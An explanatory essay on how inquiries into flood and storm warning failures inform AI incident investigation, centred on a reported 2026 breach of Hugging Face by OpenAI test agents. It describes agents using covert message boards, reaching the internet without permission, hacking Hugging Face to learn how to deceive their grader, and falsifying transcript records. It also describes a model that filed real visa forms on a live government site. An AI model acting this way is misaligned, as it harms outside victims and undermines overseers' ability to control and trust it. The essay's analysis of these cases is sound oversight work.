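# What inquiries into failed flood and storm warnings teach about investigating AI incidents

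## Warning failures and the kinds of inquiry that follow them

Forecasters can often see dangerous floods and storms coming hours or days ahead, and a timely warning lets people leave, move upstairs or stay off the roads. When people die even though someone already had that information, governments, parliaments and courts open formal inquiries into who knew what and who should have acted. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same questions. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, weeks after OpenAI staff had seen the first signs of trouble. AI investigators have little experience with such questions, but they can draw on the long record of what weather inquiries got right and wrong.

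### The warning chain

Specialists in weather warnings describe their work as a chain. Someone observes the hazard through river gauges, radar or satellites. A forecaster uses the observations to estimate what will happen. An official decides to warn, the warning goes out, and people act on it. Unlike a forecast, which describes the coming weather regardless of who will use it, a warning tells particular people about a threat so that they can respond. Different organisations often run different steps, and information can be lost at each handover. A warning failure is a break anywhere in this chain, so the term covers a warning that never came, came late, was unclear, went to the wrong people or got no response.

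Observation failed in the Ahr valley in western Germany on the evening of 14 July 2021, when a flood destroyed the river gauge at Altenahr while the water was still rising. The readings stopped when people downstream most needed them, and more than 130 people in the valley died.

In October 1987 the weak point was the forecast. Britain's Met Office expected bad weather over southern England, but its forecasts on the evening before the storm badly underestimated the wind over land. The storm killed eighteen people in Britain.

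The October 2024 floods in Valencia were forecast well, but the decision to alert the public came late. Spain's national weather agency issued its highest warning in the morning. The regional government, which controlled the alert to mobile phones, did not send it until after eight in the evening, when water had already flooded many towns. The floods killed more than 220 people.

A warning does little good if it doesn't reach the people at risk. Dutch meteorologists warned of dangerously high water before the North Sea flood of 1953, but national radio went off the air at midnight as usual. Most people in the southwest of the country were asleep during the hours when they could have left, and more than 1,800 died.

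The last step, action, can fail even when everything before it has worked. On 20 January 2016, about an inch of snow paralysed Washington, D.C., although forecasters had predicted it well. The US National Weather Service's instruction for reviewing its own performance, *Service Assessment* (2016), reproduces the charter of a team that looked into the case. Managers asked the team whether messages about the blizzard due two days later had drawn attention away from the smaller event. Scolobig (2022), in *Connecting Warning with Decision and Action*, favours warning systems that involve the public more closely and share responsibility, partly because users' needs keep changing.

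Real cases are often less simple than these examples because several things fail at once. In the Ahr valley, a gauge failed, but the district authorities also ordered evacuation very late. An inquiry that stopped at the gauge would have recommended only a sturdier gauge. Much of an investigator's skill is in finding every failure and working out which ones mattered.

### Six forms of inquiry

How far investigators get depends heavily on the inquiry's terms of reference and whether it has compulsory powers, both of which someone else decides before they start. The terms of reference are the written questions and limits set for the inquiry. Compulsory powers are legal powers to demand documents and testimony, with penalties for refusal. The table shows the usual pattern, though national law varies considerably.

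| Form | Who appoints it | What it may demand | What it produces | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-led inquiry or royal commission | Government, by formal order | Documents and sworn testimony, under compulsory powers | Public report with findings and recommendations | May criticise named people; cannot convict them |
| Parliamentary committee | Parliament | Witnesses and files, often under compulsory powers | Report, sometimes with dissenting opinions | Political blame, often along party lines |
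| Criminal investigation | Police, prosecutors or an investigating judge, under existing law | Evidence by search and seizure; suspects may stay silent | Charges or a closed file | Aims at individual guilt, which a court decides |
| Reviewer appointed by government | A minister | Usually only what people agree to give | Report with recommendations | May criticise, with no legal effect |
| Agency self-assessment | The agency's own management | The agency's logs and staff; outsiders by consent | Findings, recommendations and best practices | At the US weather agency, never below the level of an office |
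| Standing investigation body | Legislation creates it; members are in post before the accident | Documents and testimony, under compulsory powers | Probable cause and safety recommendations | May name an organisation's failure as a cause; does not settle liability |

The distinction between finding fault and ruling on liability matters most when a judge leads the inquiry. Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 bars an inquiry from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but allows it to state facts from which others will infer liability. Queensland's commission on the floods of 2010–11, led by a Supreme Court judge, went about as far toward assigning liability as a judge-led inquiry can. It asked the state's anti-corruption body to examine the conduct of three dam engineers, whom that body later cleared.

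One disaster can also lead to several kinds of inquiry at once. After the Ahr flood, the state parliament of Rhineland-Palatinate set up a committee of inquiry, while prosecutors in Koblenz investigated the former head of the district. The prosecutors closed their case in April 2024 without charges, in part because they could not prove that an earlier warning would have saved particular lives. It is reasonable to require that proof before sending someone to prison, but it is not a workable test of whether a warning system worked, so a closed criminal case should not be read as evidence that it did.

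A reviewer without the power to compel evidence can still achieve a lot when the people concerned cooperate. Ministers asked Sir Michael Pitt to review the floods that hit England in the summer of 2007, and his final report a year later made 92 recommendations. This kind of review works less well when someone has a reason not to cooperate.

The American version of agency self-assessment is stronger than it sounds. Senior managers decide whether to hold one. Under the 2016 instruction this is normally the chief operating officer, but according to the National Weather Service's public web page it is the Office of the Administrator. The team may obtain every log from the affected offices and interview any employee it considers necessary. At least one member must come from outside the agency, another must be a social or behavioural scientist, and a leader drawn from the agency must come from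 outside the affected region. Managers and lawyers comment on the draft, but nobody may change it without the leader's consent. For smaller events the agency has the much lighter after-action review, in which the staff who handled the event critique themselves in a session of two hours or less.

The instruction also sets rules for the finished report. Each numbered finding should lead to a recommendation that someone can track and close within a reasonable time. The report may praise people by name but must keep criticism at the level of an office or above. That rule probably makes forecasters more candid, but it means readers cannot learn from the report whether a particular official held back a warning. The team also cannot compel a mayor or a broadcaster to talk, and warnings can fail outside the weather agency, as they largely did in Valencia in 2024 and the Netherlands in 1953.

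A standing investigation body is a permanent agency that investigates a class of accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in aviation, shipping, railways and other transport. It does not investigate floods, but its investigations sometimes involve storms. After the cargo ship *El Faro* sank in a hurricane in 2015 with 33 people aboard, the board made recommendations about hurricane forecasts as well as about the ship. The board can also name a company in its finding of probable cause. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight as part of the probable cause of a door panel's separation from an airliner in flight.

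### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure caused harm or an unauthorised effect, or came close to it. Official definitions tend to be narrower. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give the version of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. An event counts as an incident there if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

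- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard" rather than an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise defines incidents by their effects.

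A test based on harm can leave out events worth investigating. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Any harm is hard to identify, so under the OECD's scheme this is at most a hazard. But the model got around an obstacle by acting on a real outside system that nobody had told it to touch, and an investigator would want to know about that before a worse case occurs.

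A wide definition could overwhelm investigators with trivial incidents. The weather agency's two-hour review suggests counting small events but spending little time on each. Legal thresholds have so far excluded too much. California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

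### The chain inside an AI company

Most of the recent cases involve AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task by taking a series of actions with tools. The warning chain also applies to them, with one change to its middle step. In the weather chain that step is a decision to warn, because officials cannot stop the rain, but a company that runs an AI agent can usually stop it. The steps for an AI incident are therefore a monitoring signal, its interpretation, the decision to stop the agent, notice to those at risk, and the response.

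There were early warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw an agent use an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission, and that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the June alert to the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp that the board existed or what it meant. The on-call staff in June had decided that the test could continue. This looks more like Valencia than Altenahr, because the early information existed but did not lead to a decision to act.

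OpenAI notified Hugging Face of the intrusion too late to warn it. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, then notified Hugging Face and made its involvement public on 21 July. It was as if a flooded town had reported the water before the gauge-keeper upstream noticed it. OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the model chiefly responsible and delayed some training. But the victim in such a case also has to act, and it can start revoking stolen passwords only once it knows they were stolen. In October, Hoefer reports, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Disclosure to the government helps the victim only if officials pass the news on.

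Investigating an AI incident differs from investigating a flood because AI models can reason about how someone will judge them. The Ahr would have risen exactly as it did whether or not a parliament was going to investigate the flood. But OpenAI found that many of its agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the program that would grade their work.

Attempts to correct such behaviour can spoil the evidence for the next inquiry. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide it. They also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. Investigators can try to reproduce an AI incident by rerunning the same model version with the same settings, which is impossible with a storm, but they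 can't assume that the model will behave as it did before.

The other difference is who owns the evidence. Public bodies hold most of the gauge readings, forecasts and emergency call logs from a flood, and several of the six forms of inquiry can compel them to hand these over. The evidence about an AI system usually belongs to the company under investigation. The main evidence is the transcript, the stored record of one agent's run, which contains the agent's actions and, if the company kept it, its written reasoning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the agent's permissions, the state of its memory, the versions of its tools and its messages to other agents. Outsiders rarely see any of this. When Ezell and colleagues tried to analyse a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant from public advisories, they could not tell whether the system had failed to recognise a malicious instruction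 or had recognised it and complied anyway.

A company that owns the evidence can also set an investigation's terms of reference. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes both the observation in late May and the alert of 27 June. EU rules would not have forced a wider investigation, since, as GovAI points out, they do not require an independent external one.

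Compulsory powers have begun to appear in AI investigations, but only to a limited extent. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026, Axios reported, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. In November, a bipartisan US bill proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

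## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and how it was investigated

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an AI agent to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block hacking in its commercial products. It relied on a closed test environment to keep the agents off the internet.

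Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. Some found that they could leave notes for each other on an internal OpenAI service meant to supply software packages, which let them organise themselves even though they were supposed to work alone.

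According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents got onto the internet, found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed there, and began breaking into the company's own systems on 11 July. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

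Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden data. But they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running such a check, and the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

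### Six weeks of warnings

The breach was a warning failure because OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times before it. The table follows the dates in OpenAI's report.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no action | About six weeks |
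| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the internal service as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | Two weeks |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the service; responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July | Six days |

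The public knows least about the May observation, which gave the most time to act. OpenAI describes it in a single sentence, without naming the team or saying whom the team told.

In June the monitoring worked, and the responders understood much of what they saw. It is harder to say whether they should have stopped the test. But their knowledge of the message board did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. The July team repaired the flaw it had found. OpenAI then believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but two days later the agents had rebuilt the board by a different route.

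Missing an early signal also did more damage here than it would in a flood, where ignoring a river gauge loses time but doesn't make the river stronger. OpenAI trained its main research model while the message board and the internet access were available, and agents running that model rebuilt the board in July. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply during training. Leaving the problem alone in May and June therefore probably made the July agents more dangerous.

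OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until a week after Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. Two days later, agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and set off an alert, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

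Luck played a large part in that timing. OpenAI found the events that led to the Hugging Face breach while investigating a break-in to its own systems, which it describes as separate. Hugging Face did have the server name to follow up, and might have called before long.

No one has shown that the attack ended because OpenAI decided to halt it. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven it had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed those runs, but they do not know what it was.

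### Three accounts of one breach

Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, published the first account on 27 July. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) traces how the intruders got in and moved through the company's systems. Hugging Face's staff investigated with the help of GLM 5.2, an open-source AI model. They could study the company's own side of the intrusion, but OpenAI held the transcripts that recorded what the agents were trying to do.

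The other two reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's report covers events from 20 April, when an agent wrote the first stray file to the internal service, to the shutdown of the models in late July. It also analyses how training encouraged the behaviour and lists planned remedies. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike, among others, check key findings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But it limits the report to technical lessons and says a review of how it responds to such incidents is still under way. The report therefore contains a table that times the agents' actions to the minute, but almost nothing about how employees reached their decisions.

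Three outside researchers wrote the other report: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They wrote about the agents and left the subject of OpenAI's security to the company.

Both reports attribute most of the attack to an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. METR estimates that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Both reports also treat the impossible tasks as a major cause, but they differ on two points that matter for prevention.

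OpenAI and METR give different accounts of the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it, and that many were already confident their task had no legitimate solution. Better protection for the answers would help if OpenAI is right, but it would do little about agents trying to deceive a grader. METR's account is more convincing because the agents kept attacking when they already had a way to generate the answers.

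OpenAI and METR also disagree about whether the agents managed to falsify the records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which an agent had made the record of an action differ from what happened. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and there was little sign that they were trying to deceive people. The two teams may mean different logs, but METR regarded its transcripts as the kind of record a scorer would have used.

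OpenAI was better placed to resolve the difference because it reviewed METR's text before publication and drew on the outside investigation for its own report. METR did not see OpenAI's report until it came out.

### What OpenAI asked the outsiders to investigate

OpenAI and the investigators reached an agreement on 29 July. It set seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
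2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate agents collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The others closely resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. The questions are sensible, but they all concern the models or the test, not what OpenAI's staff knew, whom they told or why they let the test run. An inquiry into the Valencia flood with similar terms of reference would have examined the rain and the rivers but not the regional government.

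OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 to 13 July, the shorter period given in some press coverage. OpenAI said the longer period began when an agent first gained administrator access to the internal service and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date, which also matches Hugging Face's account, but the investigators had no mandate to check the start date. The longer period includes the alert of 27 June, but this made little difference because no question dealt with the response to the alert.

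The agreement left out much of what an ordinary accident inquiry would cover. The investigators were not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise had spread, or how good OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were. The message boards that agents had used in training since May and the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July were out of scope. The investigation also did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

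Checking OpenAI's report was also out of scope, so METR's report cannot serve as an audit of it, even though the two came out on the same day. Through this process, no outsider has confirmed OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong in training, though it may well be correct and includes admissions that reflect badly on the company. Nor has any outsider confirmed OpenAI's statement that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the attack. METR thought the cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this.

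### Six days with the evidence

The three researchers were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days.

On the first two visits, the researchers worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, after they pointed out in a draft that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. Together the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' raw written reasoning. The researchers also had a copy of the board and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

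*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when it obtained much fuller data. If OpenAI had limited the team to the original two days, capable people working in good faith would probably have given the public a seriously mistaken account.

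To test how complete the final collection was, the team drew 100 board messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the collection captured a little over 90% of what agents had done there.

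The investigators' records from before 7 July were much less complete. They saw only one transcript from before the internal service was rebuilt on 6 July, and no message-board activity from between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI told them that the rebuild had erased the earlier messages. OpenAI writes in its own report that it preserved the old system's storage, so some of that record may survive.

The investigators could not use the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had written, but they could not test an explanation by running the model again under different conditions. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems and had to ask for each additional dataset.

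METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. It needed the credits because there was far too much evidence for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

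The use of AI agents for analysis was the weakest part of the method, and METR openly reports their errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

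The researchers saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have caught a lie. They checked its work by hand where they could. They thought an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI help, which is surely right. It is less clear why that help had to come from one of the models under investigation. A model from another developer would have made its own mistakes, but it would have had less in common with the agents it was judging.

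### Whether it set a good precedent

METR had agreed at the outset that it could publish a general description of the investigation's scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR states at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text says otherwise. The disclosed cuts include details of how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so the researchers paraphrased others.

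The three investigators nevertheless call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI let them in during its own investigation, gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and supplied more data when they complained that some was missing. Companies rarely let outsiders see such evidence. If OpenAI had published alone, nobody outside the company would have known about the falsified transcripts or had reason to doubt its account of the agents' motives.

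In a footnote, the investigators admit that two considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

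Few investigators disclose such pressure so openly, and the disclosure makes the report more trustworthy in one respect. But it also leaves readers wondering whether any sentences were softened, which they cannot check because only the redactions are marked.

Jackson and Ford, writing in the AI newsletter Transformer, credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers. But they object that a company with a great deal at stake decided who would investigate and what they would see, and also decides what to do about the findings. They point to the size of the team, the late arrival of the fuller data and the exclusion of activity before and after OpenAI's chosen dates. The investigators share some of this concern. Cotra said publicly that nobody should have to rely on companies to volunteer data or invite outsiders in, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because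 so much of the analysis came from AI.

OpenAI's control over the questions probably did more harm than its control over the wording. OpenAI had the right to redact the text, yet the published version still contains several findings that are awkward for the company. But the choice of questions kept the staff's decisions out of the investigation entirely.

The terms were defensible for an emergency arrangement that the parties had to settle within days. But they set a risky precedent, because the next company could offer three people, two days and a list of questions about its model, and call that accepted practice.

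### What came to light about May

OpenAI's account of when the trouble began changed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference in early August that it went back to 7 May. Three weeks later, OpenAI's report dated the first stray file to 20 April and the first message-board post to 12 May.

In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026) names one of the researchers, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, who works independently. He found that agents had taken over two accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. The researchers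 thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no evidence that they had succeeded. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found that this activity was part of the July attack.

OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the events of 13 May, and that it had told Hugging Face privately about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. The report disclosed only some of those events. Its entry for that day describes one agent using one exposed credential to look for a file it needed, but does not mention a second account or any probing of the servers. OpenAI's timeline also gives 26 May as the earliest confirmed date on which an agent wrote a file to an outside platform, which is almost two weeks too late if the malformed files date from 13 May.

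Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the much larger incident if it had noticed the behaviour in May. That is plausible, because the July agents had learned some of their habits in the meantime. But an OpenAI team noticed related behaviour about two weeks later and the tests continued, so better detection would have helped only if someone had also acted on the findings.

Outsiders have since linked OpenAI's agents to activity on other sites, including a dormant German wiki and RubyGems, which distributes open-source software. People familiar with the RubyGems case told reporters that OpenAI staff did not know their AI was responsible until an AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective, found the activity. The METR team's agreement excluded the question of whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, so the team had no mandate to look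 for such cases.

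## What starts an investigation and how fast it works

Governments usually set up flood inquiries one at a time, after many people have died. No law obliged Queensland to appoint a commission in January 2011 or Rhineland-Palatinate to form a parliamentary committee after the Ahr flood. In the United States, by contrast, the NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident, whether or not the public has noticed it. When an inquiry depends on a high death toll, smaller disasters and near misses tend to go unexamined, though they can expose the same weaknesses with much less harm.

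### Kerr County before July 2025

On 17 July 1987, a church camp near Comfort, Texas, tried to evacuate as the Guadalupe River rose. A bus and a van stalled in the floodwater, and ten teenagers drowned. In the early hours of 4 July 2025, the same river flooded upstream in Kerr County and killed more than 100 people there, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a summer camp for girls. That day, the county's top elected official said the county had no warning system.

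After a 2015 flood on another river in the region killed people in the town of Wimberley, Kerr County's commissioners discussed a flood warning system with sirens and better river gauges. One commissioner thought it was extravagant. The county applied to the state for about $1 million in federal grant money, but the state turned it down. In 2021 the county received about $10 million in federal pandemic aid and spent it on other things.

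Downstream in Comfort, the volunteer fire department did have sirens in July 2025, and nobody there died. This suggests the proposal deserved more serious consideration than it got. It doesn't prove sirens would have saved the campers, because the water took longer to reach Comfort and people there had more time to leave.

Each refusal was easy to defend at the time, since the cost was immediate and the next major flood might have been decades away. A refused grant application doesn't lead to an inquiry, so no investigator had to weigh the price of the sirens against what happened in 1987. An inquiry might not have changed the decisions, but it would have made officials explain them in public.

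### How long inquiries take

Once an inquiry begins, it can take anywhere from a few months to several years.

| Disaster | Inquiry | Time from disaster to report |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | Select committee of the US House of Representatives | 5½ months |
| Floods in England, summer 2007 | Sir Michael Pitt's review | Interim report after 5 months; final report after 11 |
| Floods in Queensland, January 2011 | Commission of inquiry led by a judge | Interim report after 6½ months; final report after 14 |
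| Ahr flood, July 2021 | Committee of the state parliament | About three years |

For comparison, a Texas report on the July 2025 flood came out in June 2026, eleven months after the disaster.

The Katrina committee worked quickly because it had a fixed deadline, but its speed had drawbacks. The White House withheld some of the documents the committee wanted, and the Democratic leadership refused to appoint members. The Ahr committee had much longer to hear witnesses, but its report came too late to help anyone preparing for a flood in 2022 or 2023.

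Queensland's government dealt with this problem sensibly by requiring two reports in the inquiry's terms of reference. The first was due on 1 August 2011, about three months before the next wet season. This interim report covered matters officials could still change in time, such as dam operations, forecasts, warnings and local emergency plans, and it made 175 recommendations. The commission left slower subjects, including land-use planning and the conduct of insurers, for the final report.

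The commission therefore had to advise on the next summer before it had finished establishing what happened in the last one. It later reopened its hearings over the operation of Wivenhoe Dam, which delayed the final report from January to March 2012. The interim recommendations had been public for months by then. If the commission had planned only one report, the reopened hearings would have delayed all of its recommendations.

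The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was very fast compared with flood inquiries. OpenAI and METR published their reports 44 days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. But AI companies have much less time before the next danger. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests only two days after the outage of 4–5 July. An interim report on an AI incident should therefore be due before the affected tests restart, or before the company trains another model in the same environment, rather than on a fixed date that could easily be too late.

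### What companies must report

Investigators can look into an AI incident only if someone tells them about it. Several governments now require such reports, but their rules differ in what they cover and how quickly companies must act.

| Rule | What a company must report | To whom | Deadline | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | In force |
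| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | A state office for AI | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest | Not yet in force |
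| US task force's demand | "Incidents involving their models" | Not specified | Immediately | Not issued until 9 October |

California's law covers the developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing used to train them. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
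2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused nothing close to $1 billion in known damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to deception, and only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so deception in that test could in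 principle count.

Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The state reached this view before the most relevant evidence was public, as METR did not publish its finding about falsified transcripts until 26 August. Snow may still have been right, since METR found only small tests aimed at an automated scorer, and it would be hard to show that these materially raised a catastrophic risk.

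The 15-day deadline would have made little difference anyway. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to report it, two weeks after it disclosed it publicly. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests, and the annual summary that the state will publish from 2027 will be anonymised, so outsiders may never learn of a particular incident through this system.

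New York set a shorter deadline than California but kept much of its approach. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report, starting when they learn enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. They can't wait until an investigation is complete. Both states also require notice within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that New York aligned some key definitions with California's, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have fallen below New York's threshold too.

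Europe's rules came closest to covering the attack. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice under the Act gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, but the rules do not require companies to share the lessons with the rest of the industry. It is also unclear whether the reporting duty covers the whole attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the model behind most of the attack was not, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

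An EU amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems have sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The delay matters to people harmed by such systems, but it did not affect the Hugging Face case, because a hacking test is not one of those uses.

The US task force's demand is the widest and the least defined. Its statement, reproduced in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls disclosing incidents and remedying the harm "not optional", but sets no penalty and does not define an incident. The Hugging Face breach would plainly qualify, but a company could argue in good faith that the message board seen in May did not. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or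 rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. One of its leaders, Emil Michael of the defence department, is to build the reporting system.

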